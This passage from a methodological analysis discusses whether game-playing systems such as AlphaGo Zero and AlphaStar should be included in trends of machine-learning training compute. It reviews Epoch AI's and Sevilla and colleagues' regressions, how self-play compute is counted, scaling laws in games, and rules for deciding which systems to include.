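The researchers sorted the systems by Z-value, which is the number of standard deviations between the logarithm of a system's compute and the average for systems published around the same time. A system published after 2016 counts as large-scale if its Z-value is at least 0.76. They chose this threshold to match the large systems they had first picked out by eye.

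The threshold for calling a system large-scale is low. If all systems belonged to one normally distributed group, about 22 percent would still be more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean. In one of the paper's regressions, 19 of 79 systems from 2016 onwards (24 percent) are large-scale. The number of large systems is therefore no evidence of a separate trend, and Sevilla and colleagues say they aren't confident in the distinction. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 increases the number of large-scale systems from 20 to 32, but increases the doubling time of their compute only from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

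A stranger result appears when they divide the large-scale systems at AlphaZero:

| Large-scale systems | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan to AlphaZero (2015–2017) | 3.0 months |
| AlphaZero onwards (2017–2022) | 8.7 months |
| Whole period | 10.7 months |

The first trend line ends at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the second starts at about 10^22, roughly thirty times lower. A single line fitted to the whole period is shallower than either because it spans this drop. The large-scale trend therefore shows slow growth partly because it includes the AlphaGo systems near its beginning.

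Sevilla and colleagues also argue that the large systems reflect a sharp change in funding. They cite cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. The AlphaGo Zero estimate falls to about $9 million with the more likely number of TPUs, which would still be expensive for a 2017 project but much less exceptional.

The choice of trend affects forecasts. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated that training costs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year for all systems (doubling about every 7 months), but only 0.2 for large-scale ones (about every 18 months). According to the analysis, the slower rate is partly due to the early AlphaGo outliers, which make later systems look less extreme. If the faster trend continued, the most expensive training run would cost 1 percent of US GDP by 2032.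 The analysis's best guess, which used the slower rate and a different starting cost, was 2040.

### Systems that used unusually little compute

The outlier rules also remove game-playing systems at the low end of the range. Sevilla and colleagues dropped systems more than two standard deviations below the average of their neighbours. They write that these systems often come from relatively new fields, such as poker, the cooperative card game Hanabi, and hide-and-seek. They report removing five systems in their methods section but seven in a figure caption.

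The default analysis filters out only low outliers, in order to study the systems that push compute upwards. A system must be far below average to be dropped, but only somewhat above average to join the large-scale group. The regression since 2010 includes around 100 systems, so dropping a handful should change the slope very little. It mainly reduces the scatter, which makes the trend look more regular than it would with all the systems included.

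When calculating confidence intervals, Sevilla and colleagues multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between a half and two to allow for errors. That range is reasonable for an uncertain utilization rate but far too narrow for AlphaGo Zero's self-play.

### Record-setting systems

Another way to study the largest systems is to keep only those that used more compute than every earlier one. Sevilla and colleagues did this for 2016 to 2022, with and without the two large AlphaGo systems:

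| Record-setting systems | Number | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AlphaGo Master and Zero | 7 | 8.5 months | 0.66 |
| Without them | 9 | 7.5 months | 0.93 |

Removing the two AlphaGo systems increases the number of record-setters from seven to nine, because four later systems that used less training compute than AlphaGo Zero become record-setters. Growth is then slightly faster, and the trend line fits the data much better.

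The size of the effect is uncertain because Sevilla and colleagues give the doubling time with the AlphaGo systems included as one year in their text but 8.5 months in their table. The table is probably right, since it also lists a slope of 0.4 powers of ten a year, and a one-year doubling time would need a slope of 0.3. By the table's figures, including the AlphaGo systems lengthens the doubling time by only one month.

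Small errors in compute estimates can also change which systems set records. If AlphaGo Zero used 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, it would hold the record in Epoch AI's current table until the language model Jurassic-1 passed it in August 2021, and GPT-3, at 3.1 × 10^23, would fall just short. But AlphaGo Zero's true total is more likely between 2 and 3 × 10^23, in which case GPT-3 would have taken the record more than a year earlier. A regression on record-setting systems can therefore gain or lose a point because of a 10 percent difference, which is too small for any estimation method to resolve.

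### No clear trend within games

If compute for game-playing systems followed a steady trend of its own, analysts could simply fit it separately. Sevilla and colleagues tried this for each field between 2009 and 2022:

| Field | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 6.0 months | 5.1 to 7.4 |
| Language | 36 | 4.8 months | 4.1 to 6.2 |
| Games | 13 | 4.5 months | −4.1 to 35.5 |

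The central estimate for games looks ordinary, but the interval is so wide that we can conclude almost nothing from it. A negative doubling time means that compute was shrinking. When growth is near zero, a tiny change in slope can switch the doubling time from an enormous positive number to an enormous negative one. The interval is easier to read as a slope of 0.0 to 1.1 powers of ten a year, which ranges from no growth to growth by a factor of about 12 a year.

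Sevilla and colleagues suggest that the data may be too sparse, that different games may behave like different fields, or that researchers may not have increased compute as systematically in games as elsewhere. Epoch AI's table illustrates the second possibility. Pluribus and AlphaStar came out less than four months apart in 2019, but AlphaStar's recorded compute is about 1.7 million times higher.

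More data hasn't made the trend much clearer. The table now lists 24 systems with games among their fields, from DQN in 2013 to DeepMind's DreamerV3 in 2023. A regression on them gives a slope of about 0.43 orders of magnitude per year, or a doubling every 8.4 months, with an R² of only 0.30. Most of that growth comes from the two oldest systems, DQN and the poker program SmooCT, which used very little compute. Without them, the slope falls to about 0.2 and is no longer distinguishable from zero. The recorded values also mix totals that include the compute used to choose moves with totals that don't, which adds scatter.

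### The frontier after 2018

In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI replaced the Z-value rule with its simpler top-10 definition of a frontier model. This change affects measured growth more than any single system does. From 2010 to May 2024, frontier compute grew by a factor of 5.3 a year under the new definition, while the old one gives 3.7 for the same data.

Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero when it measured the recent trend, describing them as "non-central examples of modern machine learning", but it also published results that include them. It estimated growth rates by fitting a straight line, a line that can bend once, and a line that can both bend and jump.

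| Fit | With AlphaGo Master and Zero | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 2010–2024 | 5.26x a year | 5.30x a year |
| Line with a bend, growth after it | 3.33x a year | 4.17x a year |
| Line with a jump, growth after it | 4.35x a year | 4.82x a year |

Removing the two systems barely changes the straight line, because 2017 is near the middle of the series. The line's average squared error on held-out test data falls from 0.74 to 0.53, so the two systems mostly add noise, as in the last row of the toy example.

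The largest difference is in the fit with a bend. In both versions the bend comes in January 2018, just after the two AlphaGo systems. Because the two parts of the line have to meet, these two very high points raise the line at the bend and make it less steep afterwards. Compute grows about 1,300-fold in five years at 4.2 times a year, compared with about 390-fold at 3.3 times a year.

When the trend line is allowed to jump, the segments before and after the jump don't have to meet, and the gap between the two versions shrinks. The remaining gap probably comes from slightly different jump dates and from differences in which models make the top ten.

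In the main text, Epoch AI presents 3.3 times a year as the best fit with the AlphaGo systems included. However, in its appendix, the line with a jump scores better on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters (195 against 201, where lower is better), and a footnote also lists that line as the preferred one. Without the AlphaGo systems, the line with a bend scores slightly better. The best-scoring lines give nearly the same growth rate with the two systems (4.35 times a year) as without them (4.17). The often-quoted drop to 3.3 therefore depends on the shape of the line as well as on the AlphaGo systems.

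Later models offer a check on the two rates. Epoch AI tested growth of four and five times a year by projecting forward from GPT-3. The same calculation works for 4.2 and 3.3:

| Model | Recorded FLOP | At 4.2x a year | At 3.3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 0.9 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (December 2023) | 5.0 × 10^25 | 4.9 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10^26 | 4.8 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |

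The higher rate fits better in each case. Epoch AI's fits already included GPT-4 and Gemini, so only Grok 4, a language model from xAI, tests the rates on new data. Grok 4 is a single model and its compute is an estimate, but a rate of 3.3 would have underestimated that compute by a factor of more than three.

### Current figures

Epoch AI's current trend for all notable models since 2010 doesn't exclude game-playing systems. The headline on Epoch's page gives growth of 4.4 times a year, while the results table gives 4.7, with a 90 percent interval of 4.3 to 5.2. The regression uses 428 models and has an R² of 0.60.

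The data behind this trend include AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, but their recorded compute values are low because they leave out self-play. With self-play included, AlphaGo Zero would have about 50 times the compute of any earlier model in the table, but its recorded value is a tenth of that for Google's 2016 translation system. Using the recorded values therefore affects a frontier trend in much the same way as leaving the two systems out. The largest game-playing system in the data is then AlphaStar, whose recorded compute is only about three times that of Google's language model T5-11B, released a week earlier.

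For the trend in all notable models, the choice makes almost no difference. Restoring self-play would raise each AlphaGo system by about 2.7 powers of ten. Both lie about three years before the average date in the table, and the squared distances of all the models add up to roughly 5,500:

2 × 2.7 × (−3) ÷ 5,500 = −0.003 powers of ten a year

That would lower the growth rate by less than 1 percent, because the trend is based on more than 400 models. The AlphaGo systems can distort a trend based on only seven record-setting models.

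Game-playing systems do not affect the growth rate that Epoch AI features most prominently. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives growth of 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 times, or a doubling every 5.2 months. This trend covers only the five largest language models at any time, so it excludes AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which are game-playing systems from before 2020.

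## Arguments for and against including game-playing systems in overall trends

Whether analysts should exclude AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero from a compute trend depends partly on why they are outliers. Their compute may be a poor guide to the rest of AI if they belong to a different kind of project. But if DeepMind only did early what other developers did later, excluding them removes some of the most useful data points.

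### Typical and untypical systems

Epoch AI said it left out the two systems as "non-central examples of modern machine learning" because they play games after intensive reinforcement learning and because most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data. The unstated premise is that a trend should describe typical large models, so that readers can use it to forecast the next one. In May 2024, the typical large model was a language model that learned mostly from existing text.

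Leaving out a Go program was reasonable for that purpose, but the reasons apply to more systems than Epoch AI removed. AlphaZero, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five also learned games through intensive reinforcement learning, and AlphaZero also spent nearly all its compute on self-play. Epoch AI removed only the two systems furthest above the trend, which it also calls "compute outliers". The other game-playing systems should be removed too, unless Epoch AI excluded those two for their unusually high compute, in which case the argument about central examples is unnecessary.

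What counts as central also changes. OpenAI released o1 a few months after Epoch AI's analysis, and reinforcement learning has since accounted for a much larger share of some language models' training compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes games as an "early window" into how training and inference (running a finished model) came to depend on each other. AlphaGo Zero's network was far stronger with search than without it, much as a reasoning model does better when it works through a problem before answering.

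Self-play may also become useful for general models. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) reports that a model's prediction error on natural data can fall steadily as it trains on more self-play, even without any natural data in training. The error falls at a rate comparable to that of training directly on the natural data, but levels off at a higher value. The method is still at the research stage, but if it works at scale, a leading model could one day generate most of its own training data, and a rule that excludes AlphaGo Zero for doing so would also exclude that model.

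### Compute that generated data

In AlphaGo Zero, a "simulation" is one step of the tree search. The term can be mistaken for running the game itself, which estimators usually leave out of compute totals for every system. But nearly all of the arithmetic in a simulation is a forward pass, of about 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP, through the same network that DeepMind was training. Even if updating the board and working out captures took 10,000 operations, that would be less than a millionth of the forward pass.

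Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, go as far as counting only this kind of compute. They trained AlphaZero-style agents on two board games, Connect Four and Pentago, and ignored the compute for learning because it was so small. Each update used 1,024 positions, while self-play supplied about 6,554 new ones, each with a search of up to 300 simulations:

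6,554 × 300 ÷ 1,024 = 1,920 forward passes per training example

By the s / (3r) formula, acting took about 640 times as much compute as learning, close to the factor of 500 for AlphaGo Zero.

The agents' strength rose smoothly with self-play compute, but this doesn't show that self-play compute is a better measure than learning compute. Every agent used the same search limit and the same number of new positions per update, so the two kinds of compute rose in proportion. A graph of strength against learning compute would have had the same slope.

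A better argument for excluding game-playing systems is that their compute totals aren't always comparable with those of other systems. AlphaGo Zero's full total includes the compute used to produce its training data, while GPT-3's doesn't, because GPT-3 learned from text that people had already written. All systems use compute for learning, so it makes more sense to leave out data production and compare systems by learning compute than to exclude AlphaGo Zero altogether. Its learning took only 6.4 × 10^20 FLOP, which doesn't make it an outlier.

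Whichever compute total an analyst chooses, it has to be measured the same way as the other data. Neumann and Gros found that the best network size grows roughly as compute to the power 0.62, which implies that DeepMind could have used networks up to 100 times larger for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. They caution that the rule may not carry over to Go, a much larger game for which DeepMind used a different kind of network. Repeating the comparison with AlphaGo Zero's learning compute, which is about 500 times lower, would reduce the recommended size by a factor of 500^0.62, or 47. Most of the apparent gap would disappear, but only because learning compute is a different quantity from the one used in the rest of the graph.

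### Predicting skill within a game

Epoch AI calls compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have", and people track it largely for that reason. The objection to including games is that the same amount of compute produces very different abilities in different games. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that each game may follow its own scaling law, an equation fitted to many training runs that relates performance to compute, network size or data.

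Most studies of scaling in games measure skill with Elo ratings. The difference between two players' ratings gives the stronger player's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 percent, and a lead of 400 points gives 91 percent.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and rated the snapshots by playing them against one another in about 700 million matches. Jones anchored the ratings to a program that plays perfectly on these boards. All the training took only about 500 GPU-hours.

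On every board, agents with very little compute played no better than chance, but beyond a certain point the best agents gained about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute until they reached perfect play. A curve fitted to the smaller boards also predicted the results on larger ones, and its error fell quickly as Jones included more board sizes in the fit.

In Hex, perfect play took about seven times as much compute each time the board grew by one row and one column, so a 9 × 9 board needed about 7^6, or 118,000, times as much as a 3 × 3 board. Even within this one game, compute indicates an agent's skill only if one knows the board size.

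Neumann and Gros found similar regularity in Connect Four and Pentago. They rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents, and repeated each training run six times with different random starts. In both games, the best agents gained about 220 Elo per tenfold increase in compute until they approached perfect play.

Video games are harder to study because their scores don't necessarily rise smoothly with skill. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for finishing the level. Scoring 5 or 10 points takes some ability to aim and dodge, but scoring 15 or 20 takes little more skill. Hilton and colleagues dealt with this by introducing "intrinsic performance", the least compute that any network in the family under study would need to reach the same score. If a network reaches 20 points after 10^17 FLOP, but the best-sized network in the family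 could do it with 4 × 10^16, the first network's intrinsic performance is 4 × 10^16 FLOP.

The study measured intrinsic performance in three simple video games at two levels of difficulty, one-on-one Dota 2, and an artificial task based on labelling handwritten digits. In each case, it rose predictably with network size and the amount of play, apart from an initial period, which was excluded. Developers can use this relationship to choose the best network size for a compute budget, but not to predict how many points an agent would score with more compute, because intrinsic performance is itself an amount of compute.

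Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, made and tested predictions of that kind using StarPilot and Craftax, a game in which the agent fights enemies and advances through a series of levels. To get Elo ratings for single-player games, they had every agent play the same 1,024 reserved versions of the game. They then compared agents in pairs, counting the higher score on each version as a win.

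They fitted their equations to runs of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP and compared the predictions with larger runs:

| Game | Compute | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo | Error in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10^18 | 1,152 | 1,111 | 6 points too high |
| Craftax | 10^18 | 2,043 | 2,088 | 6 points too low |
| StarPilot | 10^19 | 1,393 | 1,312 | 11 points too high |
| Craftax | 10^19 | 2,267 | 2,186 | 11 points too high |

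These are good predictions for a hundredfold increase in compute. Similar equations for the average game score were much less accurate. Both predictions at 10^19 FLOP were too high, possibly because Zheng and colleagues trained only one network size per game at that scale, and another size might have done better.

Prediction can fail even within a single game. In Craftax, the larger of two networks was ahead at 10^14 FLOP, behind at 3 × 10^14, and ahead again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the agents replaced one skill with another. They first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting when they learned to enter the dungeon, which brought more reward. The change didn't require a larger network, so the smaller one had the advantage of playing more for the same compute.

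Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, report that agents playing checkers and Oware, a board game in which players sow and capture seeds, became stronger as their networks grew, but weaker beyond a certain size. Both games tend to end in a fairly small set of positions, which therefore appear unusually often in training. The largest networks became better at judging these positions and worse at judging earlier ones, which matter more for winning.

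### Comparing one game with another

Elo gains make it possible to compare how strongly compute affects results in different games:

| Game | Elo gain for ten times the compute | Expected score with twice the compute | Expected score with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | about 500 | 70% | 95% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 59% | 78% |
| StarPilot | 241 | 60% | 80% |
| Craftax | 224 | 60% | 78% |

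The percentages assume that the opponent uses the same method and that neither player has reached the limit of the game. They don't show how abilities compare between games, because each study rated agents only against others in its own pool. A rating of 2,000 in Craftax has no particular meaning in Hex. The differences also may not come from the games themselves. Neumann and Gros suggest that one possible reason for the larger gains in Hex is that Jones made networks both wider and deeper, while they changed only the width.

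The compute needed can vary greatly between tasks. According to Hilton and colleagues, developers should train a network of a given size about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than on the digit-labelling task to use their compute efficiently. Between small images and language, the difference is only a factor of about 20. One likely reason is that an action in Dota 2 may affect the reward only much later. When the researchers artificially lengthened this delay in the digit task, the amount of experience needed grew almost linearly with it. A game's high compute total may therefore partly reflect slow feedback.

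Strength also depends on the compute available during play. Jones found that ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much search during a game. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program trained from scratch in 2.5 days on eight GPUs. It reached 3,251 Elo with 100,000 searches per move, but only 1,658 with none. With that gap, the weaker player would be expected to score about one point in 10,000 games. Both players have the same training compute because they are the same network.

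*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites an index that combines many language benchmarks and rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. Games have no such index, which supports the argument that total training FLOP is a better indicator of general capability for language models than for game-playing systems.

But the way people measure capability matters for language models too. Fogelson and colleagues point out that Elo can keep rising with compute while the win rate against a fixed opponent approaches 100 percent. A cheap smartphone can already beat any human at chess, so more compute doesn't help against humans, though it still helps against other chess programs. Similarly, a language model can approach the maximum score on a benchmark while its error rate keeps halving.

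Reinforcement learning also makes language models less predictable. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that scaling-law forecasts were highly reliable up to twice the compute for mathematics and for average scores, but varied more for coding and planning. The game studies tested much larger increases in compute, but the results aren't directly comparable because those studies measured relative skill instead of benchmark scores. If poor predictability were enough to exclude a system from overall trends, analysts would also have to consider excluding much of the compute now used to train reasoning models.

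The capability argument is a good reason not to use AlphaGo Zero to forecast language models, but a weaker reason to exclude it from a trend for all of AI, because that trend already mixes language models with image networks and other systems that have no common measure of skill.

### Prestige projects and their cost

Another argument for exclusion is that the AlphaGo systems were unusual prestige projects. Sevilla and colleagues consider this possibility and support it with cost estimates from other analysts. However, two of those estimates are considerably higher than the rental costs calculated earlier from the hardware:

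| System | Estimate cited by Sevilla and colleagues | Recalculated rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | $35 million | about $9 million |
| AlphaStar | $12 million | about $3.2 million |
| GPT-3 | $4.6 million | not recalculated |

The lower figures use the chip counts worked out earlier. AlphaStar's 384 boards would have to cost about $30 an hour each, instead of $8, to reach a total of $12 million. By the recalculated figures, AlphaGo Zero cost about twice as much as GPT-3 instead of nearly eight times as much, and AlphaStar cost less than GPT-3.

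To estimate what DeepMind paid, Carey assumed that Google's internal costs were about a tenth of its public prices, which reduces the $35 million estimate for the final run to about $3 million. The same discount would reduce the $9 million estimate to under $1 million. Comparing either discounted figure with a rental price for GPT-3 would be misleading. Carey also mentions a separate $35 million, DeepMind's upper figure for the cost of the hardware it used while developing AlphaGo Zero. Other projects used that hardware too, so it isn't the cost of one training run.

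Sevilla and colleagues also note that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar attracted a lot of media attention, which may have justified the expense, while OpenAI could earn money from GPT-3. They say they can't tell without inside knowledge whether companies expected much higher returns from some models, or whether AlphaGo was unique.

Developers' motives for training a system matter most for forecasting. A company can keep increasing its spending if the resulting models bring in enough revenue, whereas publicity from beating a Go champion is harder to repeat. But a trend in past compute measures what developers used, whatever their reasons. Outsiders rarely know those reasons, so a rule excluding prestige projects would be hard to apply fairly.

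### What a trend loses without them

The strongest reason to include game-playing systems is that they show how much compute a developer was able and willing to use. Epoch AI suggests that frontier growth slowed around 2018 partly because runs above about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. But AlphaGo Zero used about 30 times that much in 2017, so at least one company already had enough machines for certain kinds of training. An analyst who excludes AlphaGo Zero may wrongly conclude that no company had enough machines for any training run of that size.

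However, self-play was unusually easy to spread over many machines because thousands of games can run independently. DeepMind also used first-generation TPUs for it, which Google had designed only to run trained networks and which couldn't have trained GPT-3. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence of how much computation a company could devote to one project in 2017, but weaker evidence that anyone could have used that much to train a language model.

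Removing data after seeing its effect risks bias, even when the analyst has a plausible reason. Sevilla and colleagues picked outliers by eye, then fitted thresholds to match their choices. The thresholds make the selection repeatable, but it still depends on what they saw on the graph.

Removing the AlphaGo systems lowers the growth rate in an early series and can raise it in a later one, so an analyst could also use this exclusion to support opposite conclusions at different times. Epoch AI reduced this risk by publishing both results.

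Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning appears to include the compute used to generate answers. Counting that compute while excluding AlphaGo Zero because it generated its own data would be inconsistent. The two systems differ in degree, since generating answers took about 4 percent of R1's combined pretraining and reinforcement learning compute, while self-play took more than 99 percent of AlphaGo Zero's.

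An analyst could exclude systems that spent more than half of their compute generating data. That limit would separate these two models but might not work for later ones. A language model would cross it if reinforcement learning took two thirds of its training compute and its developer discarded nine in ten answers, because generation would then take about 51 percent of the total. It would be strange to drop the largest language model from a trend for that reason.

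### Matching the data to the question

Much of the disagreement comes from using one trend for several purposes. Forecasting electricity demand requires data on all the computation that chips performed, while forecasting language ability requires data on comparable models.

| Question | Include game-playing systems? | Most useful measure |
|---|---|---|
| How much were developers willing to spend? | Yes | Cost, on the same price basis for every system |
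| How much hardware did training require? | Yes | Chip-hours by type, or learning plus acting compute |
| How capable will the next language model be? | Usually not | Language-model compute, plus benchmark results |
| How many models will cross a legal threshold? | Only if the law covers them | Compute counted by that law's rules |

FLOP can be a misleading measure of spending because the same arithmetic costs less on some chips and in some number formats. As a measure of hardware demand, learning compute alone would miss most of the machines that DeepMind used for AlphaGo Zero. It would also miss the tuning runs and failed experiments that developers carry out for all kinds of models, so the sum of final training runs understates total demand.

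The EU's compute threshold for extra duties would not apply to AlphaGo Zero, however much compute DeepMind had used, because it isn't a general-purpose model. But a regulator forecasting when general-purpose models will cross the threshold should count the compute used to generate non-public data, because the European Commission's guidelines do. Whether a system is excluded then depends on what it can do, not on how it learned.

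### Ways to reduce the problem

Publishing the fits with and without the disputed systems is easy and shows readers how much the trend depends on those systems. This works less well when several choices are disputed, because three yes-or-no decisions produce eight possible trends, and people will tend to quote whichever one appears in the headline. Any errors in the compute estimates also carry over to both fits, so publishing both doesn't correct estimates that leave out self-play.

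Tracking language models separately avoids comparing them with Go programs, but it can distort the trend in another way. Epoch AI found that training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024. For the ten largest language models at any time, growth slowed to about fivefold a year after mid-2020. Epoch AI attributes the faster early growth to language models catching up with the largest systems in other fields. A reader who saw only the language series could mistake this catching up for growth at the frontier of AI as a whole.

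Separate series also need enough data. The fit by Sevilla and colleagues for 13 game-playing systems was too uncertain to establish whether compute was growing. Dividing those systems into board games, poker and video games would make the systems in each group more comparable but leave fewer data points per group.

**Robust regression** can reduce the influence of unusual points. Theil–Sen regression, for example, takes the median of the slopes between all pairs of systems. In the earlier example of seven systems from 2012 to 2018, raising the 2017 system's compute a hundredfold changed the ordinary slope from 0.60 to 0.74. Of the 21 pairs, 15 don't involve that system and still have a slope of 0.60, so the Theil–Sen slope stays at 0.60. Raising the 2016 system's compute a hundredfold as well wouldn't change it either.

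A robust method limits the effect of outliers without anyone choosing which systems to remove. But it doesn't show whether a point is high because of an estimation error, an unusual project or the start of a lasting change. It also wouldn't make the totals consistent. If half of the estimates included acting and half didn't, the method would still combine two different quantities.

Choosing a broader group of models can have a similar effect. Sevilla and colleagues caution against relying on record-setting models because outliers are likely to dominate such trends. Epoch AI instead follows the ten largest models at any time. When it tried every number from 5 to 20 in place of ten, its estimate of long-run growth stayed between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year. The long-run rate is therefore stable, but the recent rate can still depend on whether the AlphaGo systems are included.

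Analysts could decide in advance which systems to include. For example, a rule could include the ten largest models at any given time, count the compute used for both learning and acting, and exclude no system because of its position on the graph. Such a rule prevents people from choosing exclusions that give a preferred result. It works best for future data, since everyone writing a rule today already knows about AlphaGo Zero. The rule will also need changes when developers invent new training methods. Analysts can limit the harm from these changes by giving a reason for each one and applying it to old systems as well as new ones.

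Recording the compute for learning and acting separately most directly addresses the dispute over generated data, because analysts can apply the same measure to every system without removing any. The main obstacle is missing information. The hardware method often can't separate the two when they share chips, and companies rarely publish how many answers their language models generated during reinforcement learning. Where only a combined total is available, the database should label it as combined instead of guessing the split.

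Even with separate totals, analysts can't compare skill at Go with skill at writing, or tell why a company paid for a project. For a general compute trend, they should probably keep the game-playing systems, record compute for learning and acting separately, and set the inclusion rule before adding new data. It is too late to set the rule in advance for older data, so analysts should publish those results with and without the disputed systems. Forecasts of language models should use a language-model series and include the compute for generating answers whenever the developer has disclosed enough to estimate it.
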